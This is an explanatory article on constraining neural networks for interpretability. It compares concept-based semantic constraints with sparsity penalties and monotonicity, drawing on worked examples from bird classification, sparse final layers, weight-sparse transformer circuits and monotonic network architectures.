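# Semantically meaningful constraints for interpretable neural networks, compared with sparsity and monotonicity

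## What it means to constrain a network for interpretability

A neural network is interpretable to the extent that a person can follow how it gets from its input to its output. Ordinary training adjusts the network's many parameters until its outputs are right, but does not require the values in between to mean anything. Researchers who want to understand a network can study it after training or restrict beforehand what it can learn. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that "obeys a domain-specific set of constraints" that make it, its predictions or its data easier for people to understand.

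Early constraints, such as sparsity and monotonicity, restricted a model's form. Sparsity leaves most features, weights or activations at zero, so people have only a few to interpret. Monotonicity means that raising a given input never lowers the output (or never raises it), whatever the other inputs are. Semantically meaningful constraints, or semantic constraints, tie a part of the network to something a person can recognise, such as a wing, an example photograph or the concept "striped chest".

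### From pixels to a species name

Suppose a network has to identify the species of a bird in a photograph. Its input is a grid of pixel values, and its output is one score per species. Stanford's course notes *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* treat everything between the pixels and the scores as a single function. This function is made up of layers of units. Each unit computes one number, called its activation, by taking a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, adding a constant, and applying a simple function $\sigma$, which often just replaces negative values with zero.

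$$a_j^{l} = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_{jk}^{l}\,a_k^{l-1} + b_j^{l}\Big)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constants $b$. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) describes how the input values feed forward through all the hidden layers to produce the activations of the output layer.

Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers. A convolutional filter is a small matrix of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a feature map, which *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes as an image stripped of every pattern except the one the filter picks out. A filter for dark stripes gives low activations over plain sky and high ones over a streaked chest, but it may also give high ones over a slatted fence.

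The loss compares the network's scores with the true label and returns a single number that measures the error. This number is low when the right species gets a high score. Training repeatedly computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in that direction.

Neural networks can learn recognisable structure without any constraint that requires it. The survey *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) describes what visualisations show in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Units in the lower layers detect corners and textures, those in the middle layers detect object parts such as faces and legs, and those near the output respond to whole objects or scenes. However, a single unit may respond to both human and animal faces, and this mixing increases towards the output.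 Many semantic constraints are designed to make this partly formed structure cleaner.

### The bird dataset

Much of the work on semantic constraints uses the bird photographs from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (CUB), for which Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected 11,788 pictures of 200 species from Flickr. The official split, which Hugging Face's *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011) Dataset* reproduces, has 5,994 training pictures, or about 30 per species, and 5,794 test pictures. Identifying the species is hard because many sparrows look almost identical even to expert birdwatchers, and one species can look quite different in flight, on water or half hidden by branches. With hand-designed image features, Wah and colleagues reached 10.3% accuracy on the uncropped pictures, compared with 0.5% for guessing, and 17.3% when they gave their classifier the true positions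 of the body parts.

The dataset is especially useful here because of its extra labels. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, marked 15 body parts in every picture and answered 28 questions about it, such as what colour the belly is. The answers yield 312 yes-or-no attributes. Five workers located each part, and the dataset records the median of their clicks. Wah and colleagues caution that such labels are more error-prone and subjective than species names. Caltech also warns on the dataset's official page that some pictures appear in ImageNet, so a network's initial training on ImageNet may have included pictures from the test set.

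### Penalties, architectures and extra labels

Rudin and colleagues write constrained training as one optimisation problem: minimise the average loss plus a constant times an interpretability penalty, subject to a condition that the model must satisfy outright. The penalty is a soft constraint and the condition a hard one. The soft part alone reads

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda P$$

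where $P$ grows as the network departs from the desired form and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that matters.

An invented example shows what the weight does. Let $P$ measure how much each filter fires outside a single body part, with zero for filters that never do. Let the task loss be the usual cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right species. Network A has a task loss of 0.50, which means it typically gives the right species a probability of about 0.61, and a penalty of 0.80. Network B has a task loss of 0.60, for a typical probability of about 0.55, and a penalty of 0.30. Network C is degenerate because its filters never fire. Its penalty is therefore zero, but it gives every species a probability of 1 in 200, for a task loss of 5.30.

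| Weight λ | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 5.30 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 5.30 | B |
| 20 | 16.50 | 6.60 | 5.30 | C |

Training switches from A to B at λ = 0.2, where both totals are 0.66. Above that value, it selects the tidier filters, with slightly worse predictions. At λ = 20, it selects a network that is perfectly tidy but useless. Rudin and colleagues suggest choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-out data, or by asking users how much accuracy they would give up.

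Even where B wins, its penalty is still 0.30, and nothing limits how badly its filters stray on a photograph unlike those in training. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, stress this weakness: a penalty only encourages the property, while an architecture can guarantee it for every input, including inputs far from the training data. Architectural constraints are older than interpretability research. A convolutional layer is one, since it assumes that the input is an image, and in return it needs far fewer weights. For interpretability, a designer might let the output layer read nothing except a short list of concept values:

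$$f(z) = f\big(c_1(z), \dots, c_l(z)\big)$$

In such a network, changing the picture cannot change the species scores unless it changes at least one concept value. The architecture guarantees this for any weights.

Neither device attaches names to what the network learns. A penalty can push a filter towards one region of the bird without any indication that the region is the beak, and a layer with ten slots does not specify which slot stands for "striped chest". One remedy is supervision with extra labels. Each training photograph then comes with a species and a list of concepts, and a second loss term rewards the network for getting the concepts right. This term has the same form as other penalties, but it requires somebody to produce the labels, and the network inherits the labellers' mistakes. Designers often combine the three devices. A concept bottleneck, for example, has an architecture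 that lets only concept values through and uses labels to fix what each value should stand for.

### Explanation after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a network that a separate method produces after training. Du and colleagues contrast it with intrinsic interpretability, which designers build into the model's own structure. Post-hoc methods leave the network, and so its accuracy, unchanged, but it is difficult to make their explanations faithful to the network. Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that a completely accurate explanation would be the original model itself. Any simpler explanation differs from the model somewhere, and users often do not know where.

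Probing and occlusion, two common methods for explaining a finished network, can both mislead. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept, such as "striped chest", from the network's activations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The network may not use it to classify the species. Occlusion covers part of the image and records how the network's scores change, but the cover is itself an input and can affect those scores. In an example from Du and colleagues, a green patch may count as evidence for grass.

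Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use a causal test for intrinsic interpretability. The interpretable components must lie on the path of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. They still count as intrinsic some hybrid designs with a side channel, through which information reaches the output without passing through the named concepts, but they note that such designs lose part of the correspondence between explanation and computation. A component can also be part of the computation without explaining it well. Attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input counts in some networks, are a standard example. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) classes them as intrinsic in a procedural sense, because the network computes them anyway, but requires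 the same tests of faithfulness for them as for post-hoc explanations, since they do not necessarily reflect what mattered to the prediction.

### Where form ends and meaning begins

The contrast between semantic constraints and sparsity or monotonicity goes back to a short passage in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey by Du and colleagues. They first discuss sparsity terms and "semantic monotonicity constraints", which make a model simpler and so easier to understand. They then write that "more semantically meaningful constraints" could improve interpretability further, and give two examples. Interpretable convolutional networks add a loss to the higher layers so that filters learn to detect natural objects. Capsule networks use groups of units whose joint activations can represent, for instance, an object's position and pose. The version published in *Communications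 of the ACM* keeps the passage.

The phrase "more semantically meaningful" rightly implies a difference of degree, because monotonicity constraints are already semantic. A designer who requires that a larger measured wingspan never lower the score for "albatross" has to know that the input is a wingspan and that albatrosses have long wings. Sparsity requires no such knowledge, since it treats all features alike.

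Whether sparsity and monotonicity make a model interpretable also depends on the kind of data. The columns of a table have names, so people can understand a model that uses four of them, each with a known direction of effect. Rudin and colleagues say that sparsity is usually part of interpretability for tabular data but generally not for photographs, and ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Because pixels have no names, the recognisable things in a photograph have to be found in the network or built into it. This is probably the main reason semantic constraints developed mainly in work on images.

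Du and colleagues warn that building constraints directly into a model often reduces its accuracy. Later authors have disputed how general this is. Rudin and colleagues grant that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, particularly in very small models, but see no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues call the trade-off an artefact of model design. Some of the disagreement is about what to compare. On a fixed training set, restricting the functions a network can choose from can never lower the best attainable training loss. But it can leave that loss almost unchanged, because many problems have a large number of different models with nearly equal accuracy, and one of them may happen to satisfy the constraint. Rudin and colleagues also consider the whole course of a project, in which people who can read their model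 notice and repair faults in the data. The effect of a given constraint on a given network's accuracy still has to be measured.

The field has since drawn its internal borders differently. Gao and colleagues, who survey language models, sort intrinsic methods by five design principles:

- functional transparency, where the computation has a readable mathematical form, such as a sum of one curve per input;
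- concept alignment, which matches internal variables to human concepts;
- representational decomposability, which keeps distinct factors in separate parts of the network's internal space;
- explicit modularization, where a router sends each input to separate modules;
- latent sparsity induction, which pushes an otherwise standard network towards using few weights or units at a time.

Sparsity thus has its own category, but monotonicity does not. Semantic constraints in the older sense fall mostly under concept alignment and decomposability. Gao and colleagues do not treat the five categories as strictly separate. They also warn that sparsity does not guarantee clear meaning, since a unit that rarely fires may still fire for several unrelated things.

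### Two questions for every constraint

Because these constraints differ so much, comparing them requires a common test. We can ask of each one whether the interpretable part of the network actually drives the output, and whether the human description of that part matches what it encodes.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew a similar distinction between faithfulness, which is how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They worry most about interpretations that are convincing but unfaithful, such as one that misleads a judge about why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. Plausibility is a weak standard for a description because a convincing label can be wrong.

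Madsen and colleagues, whose company Guide Labs trained the language model Steerling-8B under concept constraints, use a stricter pair of criteria. Causal faithfulness requires that the named variable take part in computing the output, and that the explanation predict what happens when someone changes the variable. The difference $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}|$ between the actual change in a score, $\Delta$, and the change the explanation implies, $\hat{\Delta}$, must stay within a stated tolerance. Suppose that, according to the explanation, "striped chest" contributes 2.0 to the score for song sparrow. Setting it to zero and running the network again should then lower the score by about 2.0. The change must also be of a kind that training prepared the network for, because forcing a concept to an absurd value reveals little about its normal role.

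Semantic faithfulness requires that the description be accurate and that the named variables account for a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder reported. Madsen and colleagues treat this second requirement, coverage, as semantic, but it concerns what drives the output at least as much. For example, a network may detect striped chests perfectly while nine tenths of the evidence for its prediction comes through a side channel outside the named variables.

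The opposite failure is leakage, where a concept's value carries information that the concept's name does not describe. Madsen and colleagues imagine a variable labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. The label is incomplete even if every prediction about the effect of changing the variable is correct. In the bird network, a unit called "striped chest" might also encode information about the background that helps the species score.

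A hard constraint can guarantee by construction that the output depends only on the named part. It is harder to guarantee that the name fits, because that depends on what people mean by the word. Barbiero and colleagues try to do this by computing a concept's direction in the network's internal space from pairs of examples that people have ranked, so that the rounder object in each pair gets the higher value for "round". If the pairs are suitably independent, the method can reproduce the human ranking of those examples. Whether the value also tracks roundness in a new picture still has to be checked.

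## Sparsity: fewer features and fewer connections

Sparsity is the least semantic of the constraints. How much it helps a reader understand the network depends on where the zeros are and which features and connections remain.

### The L0 and L1 penalties

Take a model whose output is a weighted sum of features, with weights $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_p$. The L0 penalty counts the weights that are not zero, and the L1 penalty adds up their absolute values:

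$$\|\beta\|_0 = \#\{j : \beta_j \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\beta\|_1 = \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The L0 penalty measures the length of the list directly, but it is hard to minimise. It jumps by 1 as soon as a weight leaves zero and is flat everywhere else, so it has no slope for training to follow. Trying every possible list is also infeasible, since there are about $6 \times 10^{47}$ ways to choose 20 features from 2,048. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* that the L0-limited problem in their own method is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast way to solve every case. The L1 penalty does have a slope. In a linear model, it also sets many weights to exactly zero and keeps the problem convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

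An invented example shows how. Suppose the score for song sparrow is a weighted sum of four features, which are uncorrelated and scaled to the same variance. Let $b$ be the best weight for a feature when there is no penalty. With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, each weight can be found separately by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta - b)^2 + \lambda|\beta|$$

and the solution, known as soft-thresholding, is

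$$\beta = \operatorname{sign}(b)\,\max(|b| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

Every weight moves towards zero by $\lambda$, and any weight smaller than $\lambda$ in magnitude becomes zero. The table uses $\lambda = 0.5$. For comparison, it includes an L0 penalty of 0.125 per nonzero weight, which has the same cut-off, and a squared penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\beta^2$.

| Feature | No penalty | L1 | L0 | Squared |
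|---|---|---|---|---|
| streaked chest | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| long bill | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.53 |
| brown back | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| twigs in background | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |

For "brown back", moving the weight away from zero reduces the error by at most 0.4 per unit, while the L1 penalty rises by 0.5 per unit, so the weight stays at exactly zero. For "streaked chest", the error falls faster than the L1 penalty rises until the weight reaches 1.5. The squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so a small nonzero weight always reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, and no feature is removed. Unlike the L0 penalty, the L1 penalty also shrinks the weights that remain nonzero.

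The simple formula no longer holds when features are correlated, as real features usually are. If two features nearly duplicate each other, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, sometimes on slight evidence. A feature missing from the list may therefore still be relevant to the bird.

### Short lists and readable lists

The usual argument for sparsity is that people can hold only a few separate items in working memory at once. The psychologist George Miller estimated about seven in 1956, and later estimates are nearer four. A person can check a score with four terms by hand, see which term mattered most and work out what would happen if one changed, but nobody can do this with 2,048 terms.

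But the argument assumes that each item means one thing to the reader, as "streaked chest" does. To find out what "unit 1337" responds to, the reader has to look through many pictures, and the answer may be streaked chests, slatted fences and piano keys. Even a list of only four such units is unreadable.

### Sparse inputs and subnetworks

Tables of data have named columns, and Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, designed a sparse network for such data. It consists of $k$ small subnetworks. Each one receives a single number, a weighted sum of the inputs, and turns it into another number along a learned curve $h_j$. The output adds up the curves:

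$$g\big(\mathbb{E}(y \mid x)\big) = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j\, h_j(w_j^{\top} x)$$

Here $g$ is a fixed function that suits the type of outcome, such as yes or no. An earlier network by Vaughan and colleagues had this form, but Yang and colleagues argue that a sum of curves is explainable only if the model meets further constraints.

Two of their constraints are L1 limits. The limit $\sum_i |W_{ij}| \le T_1$ keeps down the number of inputs each subnetwork uses, and $\sum_j |\beta_j| \le T_2$ keeps down the number of subnetworks. Each subnetwork's curve must also have mean zero and variance one over the data. Otherwise, training could shrink $\beta_j$ and enlarge the curve by the same factor, which would satisfy the limit without removing any subnetworks. A smoothness constraint limits the average squared second derivative of each curve, so that its shape is simple enough to describe.

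The remaining constraint is orthogonality, $W^{\top}W = I$, which makes the weight vectors of different subnetworks perpendicular. Without it, two subnetworks can read almost the same combination of inputs, and nobody can tell which of them is responsible for an effect. Orthogonality does not remove all ambiguity. A model that depends only on $x_1$ can also be written as

$$x_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)$$

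This version has two perpendicular subnetworks, and both appear to use $x_2$. Yang and colleagues prove that the model has a unique form if at most one curve is a straight line and any quadratic curves have different coefficients. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, a tight sparsity limit $T_2$ also rules out the misleading two-part version, which needs $|\beta_1| + |\beta_2| \approx 1.41$, while the simple version needs only 1.

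In six simulated settings, the network's accuracy was better than or close to that of standard methods such as support vector machines and an ordinary neural network. Its readability depends heavily on $T_1$. Each weight vector has length one, so with $T_1 = 1$ it can have only one nonzero entry, and every curve then shows the effect of one named column. With a larger $T_1$, a subnetwork might take 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt as its input. Both columns have names, but someone still has to decide what the combination means.

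### A sparse final layer

In photographs, the features worth listing are inside the network. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, split a trained network into two parts: a feature extractor, which they leave unchanged, and a final linear layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, this layer has 2,048 weights for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or about two million in total. They refit it with the elastic net, a mixture of the L1 and squared penalties:

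$$\lambda\Big[\alpha\|\beta\|_1 + (1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2\Big]$$

The squared part spreads weight across correlated features instead of picking one. Solving the problem for a series of $\lambda$ values gives layers that range from empty to fully dense. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, a layer with about 20 features per class was still accurate.

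They then tested whether the most heavily weighted features account for the predictions. The table gives accuracy in percent with all features, with only the top features (ten for images, five for text), and with only the remaining features.

| Task | Dense: all | Dense: top few | Dense: others | Sparse: all | Sparse: top few | Sparse: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
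| Places-10 (scenes) | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Film review sentiment | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Insulting comments | 72.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |

The sentiment row is the most striking. The dense layer does little better than guessing with only its top five features, and it loses almost nothing without them. Explaining this classifier by its five largest weights would therefore mean describing features it can do without. The sparse layer's prediction depends entirely on its top five features. The effect of sparsity on performance ranges from a loss of nearly six points on Places-10 to a gain of more than four points on insults.

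Wong and colleagues needed post-hoc methods to find out what the features were, including one that generates an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. These images are often hard to interpret for ordinary image networks, so the main examples come from networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. Such networks have more recognisable features but are less accurate, at 61.2% on ImageNet with a dense final layer. Sparsity alone lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points, while the switch to more recognisable features lowered it by nearly 13.

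In text classifiers, words make the features easier to name, and the short lists exposed a fault in a detector of toxic comments. Other researchers had retrained the detector to stop treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity. Fitting a sparse final layer showed that the retrained detector treated them as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to a toxic comment could lower its score from 0.52 to 0.49, changing its classification to non-toxic. Wong and colleagues also found that people could predict a model's choices better when its final layer was sparse.

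### A transformer with almost all its weights at zero

A sparse final layer leaves everything beneath it dense. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, went much further and set nearly all the weights of a language model to zero. (This is a team at OpenAI, not the Gao and Meng who surveyed interpretable language models.)

Their model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called channels, which every layer can read and add to. Some layers, called MLP layers, contain neurons that process one token at a time. Others contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one, and copies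 a value mainly from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

In a dense transformer, every neuron connects to every channel, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. This is difficult when each neuron can have only a few connections.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero, which makes the L0 limit a hard constraint. A smooth approximation to the L0 penalty gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced the share of weights they kept from all of them to the target, which was about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Training still computed an update for every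 weight, so a weight at zero could become nonzero again if its update was large enough. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero at each point in the network. They left one part dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token, because its meaning is obvious and it means the sparse weights don't have to store such pairs.

To see whether this made the model easier to understand, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can carry out a task by themselves. They wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. They gave every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes a channel) an on-off switch, and trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. A node that is off stays at its average activation. They aimed for a task loss of 0.15,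 which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

A circuit's size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, between its nodes. When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code about equally well, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Switching off only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the small circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

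### How one circuit closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. An early MLP layer writes to two channels at the opening mark. One channel is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
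2. A later attention head uses the channel that detects any mark as its key. At the end of the string its query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the other channel, which records the type of mark, to the end of the string.
4. A positive value there raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account separately. For example, when they replaced the query with a true constant on all kinds of training text, the loss rose less than a fifth as much as when they removed the query.

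Another circuit gives better evidence of understanding because it could be used to predict a mistake. The model chooses between one closing bracket and two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and checking whether the average is high enough. In a very long nested list, the average should fall too low, so the model should wrongly close only one bracket. The full model failed on such lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

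These examples are favourable. The researchers chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each. The main components of the string circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance. In harder tasks, concepts are still partly spread across several nodes.

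### Small circuits can mislead

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports a replication with sparse models trained on simple stories. Their circuits were again usually smaller than a dense model's, but on one of three tasks only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and only slightly. The problem was that the search for circuits could also find one for a task the model had no reason to have learned. Drori invented a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

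Another test used sentences with two names, in which the first name determined the right pronoun. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite gender. Many of the circuits did this, and on sentences with two men or two women they gave the right pronoun almost no probability. The full model gave it an average probability of 0.81, so it must have worked differently. Some nodes also changed their meaning when the rest of the network was turned off.

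These circuits are readable but not faithful. Drori stresses that the fault lies in the search for circuits, not necessarily in the sparse model. The problem may also be worse in this replication, which set inactive nodes to zero instead of to their averages because zeroing gave smaller circuits. Correct predictions about new inputs, like the one about long lists, are much harder to get from an unfaithful circuit.

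### What sparse training costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On the H100, a common processor for AI, the units that work on blocks can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues therefore think weight-sparse models are unlikely to match the most capable models. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both limits.

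A finished dense model can be made sparse, which avoids training a sparse model from the start. Yan and colleagues approximated each of the 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, as a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$, and then trained the nonzero values further. The resulting model predicted text as well as a model trained to be sparse from the start (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45) and needed less than 1% as much training text, not counting what went into GPT-2 itself. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained sparse did little or no harm, so that model did not rely on it. However, only about 68% of the weights were zero in this comparison, so it is weak evidence about models in which 99.9% are zero.

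A model made sparse after training may also work differently from the original. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a finished model's attention sparse. The resulting attention patterns matched the original ones only somewhat better than chance. Gao and colleagues tried to keep a sparse model's computation close to a dense model's by training the sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate its activations into the dense model's. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and passed the change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. Fewer weights do not guarantee a simpler computation either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from a vision transformer made the remaining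 weights more modular but did not make the computation more modular.

### Finding names for what is left

Researchers named one channel the "quote detector", but its only label in the model is its position, 985. Sparse training produced the channel, and people had to work out what it does. Language models can now do some of this work, which makes it possible to measure how much of a sparse network has a simple description.

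Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe single weights. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for recognising those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". For the rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else could recover at most a quarter. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

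In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the surviving weights still have no verified description. Some may have a meaning that these rules cannot express, since the rules use only nearby tokens. A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Still, the method can correct names that are too broad. One neuron appeared to detect numbers in general, but some of its nine input weights responded specifically to numbers with one, two or three digits.

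Sparse activations may be a less compute-intensive way to get readable units. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time. A language model described each of 100 neurons from examples, then used the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on new examples. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for chance. Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well.

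Some researchers now doubt that dense networks need this treatment. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons in an ordinary language model are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the neurons of ordinary language models are already sparse and can be described concisely. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata), also from Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in a well-known early image network. With later improvements in architecture and the same training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

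This is hard to reconcile with the low scores for dense models in the other two studies. The difference may be partly because those models were very small and single weights are harder to describe than neurons. If Goodfire's researchers are right, weight-sparse training offers much less benefit for the enormous amount of compute it requires. Each neuron would still need a description, which Tigges and colleagues use AI agents to write and test.

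## Monotonicity: a fixed direction of effect

Sparsity limits how many features a reader has to consider but does not specify what each one does. A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction in which an input can move the output. For example, most people would expect that extra floor area never lowers the price of a house if nothing else changes. An unconstrained network that predicts house prices can learn the opposite from a few large, cheap houses in its training data.

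### Floor area and house prices

Formally, the designer splits the input into $x_\alpha$, the features with a required direction, and $x_{\neg\alpha}$, all the others. The network $f$ is monotonic in $x_\alpha$ if

$$f(x_\alpha, x_{\neg\alpha}) \le f(x'_\alpha, x_{\neg\alpha}) \quad \text{whenever } x_\alpha \le x'_\alpha$$

for every value of the other features. When $x_\alpha$ has several entries, $x_\alpha \le x'_\alpha$ means that no entry is larger on the left than on the right. If $f$ has a slope everywhere, the condition is the same as $\partial f/\partial x_i \ge 0$ for every feature $i$ in $\alpha$. For a feature that should lower the output, the designer reverses its sign.

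The condition only compares a house with an otherwise identical one. Large houses in the countryside may cost less than small city flats, and a model that predicts this can still be monotonic in floor area. The designer also has to consider which features stay fixed. If floor area is fixed, an extra bedroom makes the other rooms smaller, so there is no clear reason to require that it raise the price.

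Violations of monotonicity are easy to miss in plots that vary one feature at a time. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu et al., 2020) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset of people arrested in Florida that researchers use to predict who will reoffend within two years. Four of its 13 features count earlier offences, and a higher count should never lower the predicted risk. For one person in the data, a trained network met this requirement when each count varied alone, but a combination of lower counts gave a higher risk.

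### Non-negative weights

The oldest way to guarantee monotonicity is to make the weights non-negative. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2023) traces this method to 1993. If every weight between floor area and the price is at least zero, and every activation function is increasing, then a larger area cannot lower the output of any unit it reaches, so it cannot lower the price. Features without a required direction of effect may have weights of either sign in the first layer.

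This fails with ReLU, the popular activation function that replaces negative values with zero. ReLU is convex, meaning its slope never falls as its input grows. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, and so is ReLU applied to a convex function. The whole network is therefore convex and cannot represent diminishing returns. If houses of 50, 100 and 150 square metres cost €200,000, €300,000 and €350,000, a convex function that is right for the smallest and largest houses can predict at most €275,000 for the middle one. Adding units does not help. When Runje and Shankaranarayana fitted such a network to $x^3$ between −1 and 1, where the left half of the curve is concave, 32 units did hardly better than 2.

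Their repair is to use three activation functions in each layer, each for a share of the units. Built from ReLU, these are

$$\max(x, 0), \qquad \min(x, 0), \qquad \max(-1, \min(x, 1))$$

All three functions are increasing, so the network is still guaranteed to be monotonic. The second is concave and can represent diminishing returns. The third is flat at both ends, so a steep version of it approximates a step. Steps can be combined to approximate any continuous monotonic function on a bounded range, and Runje and Shankaranarayana prove that this requires at most as many layers as there are inputs.

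*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that alternating between activation functions that flatten out on the left and ones that flatten out on the right is enough. Non-positive weights are more expressive than non-negative ones because reversing the sign from layer to layer has the same effect as alternating the functions. It is still an open question whether functions that never flatten out, such as Leaky ReLU, can also be used.

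### A bounded slope plus a linear term

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, leave the signs of the weights free and limit the slope instead. They train a network $g$ whose slope in every input stays between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, then add $\lambda$ times each input in the monotonic set $S$:

$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in S} x_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 0 \le \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \le 2\lambda \ \text{ for } i \in S$$

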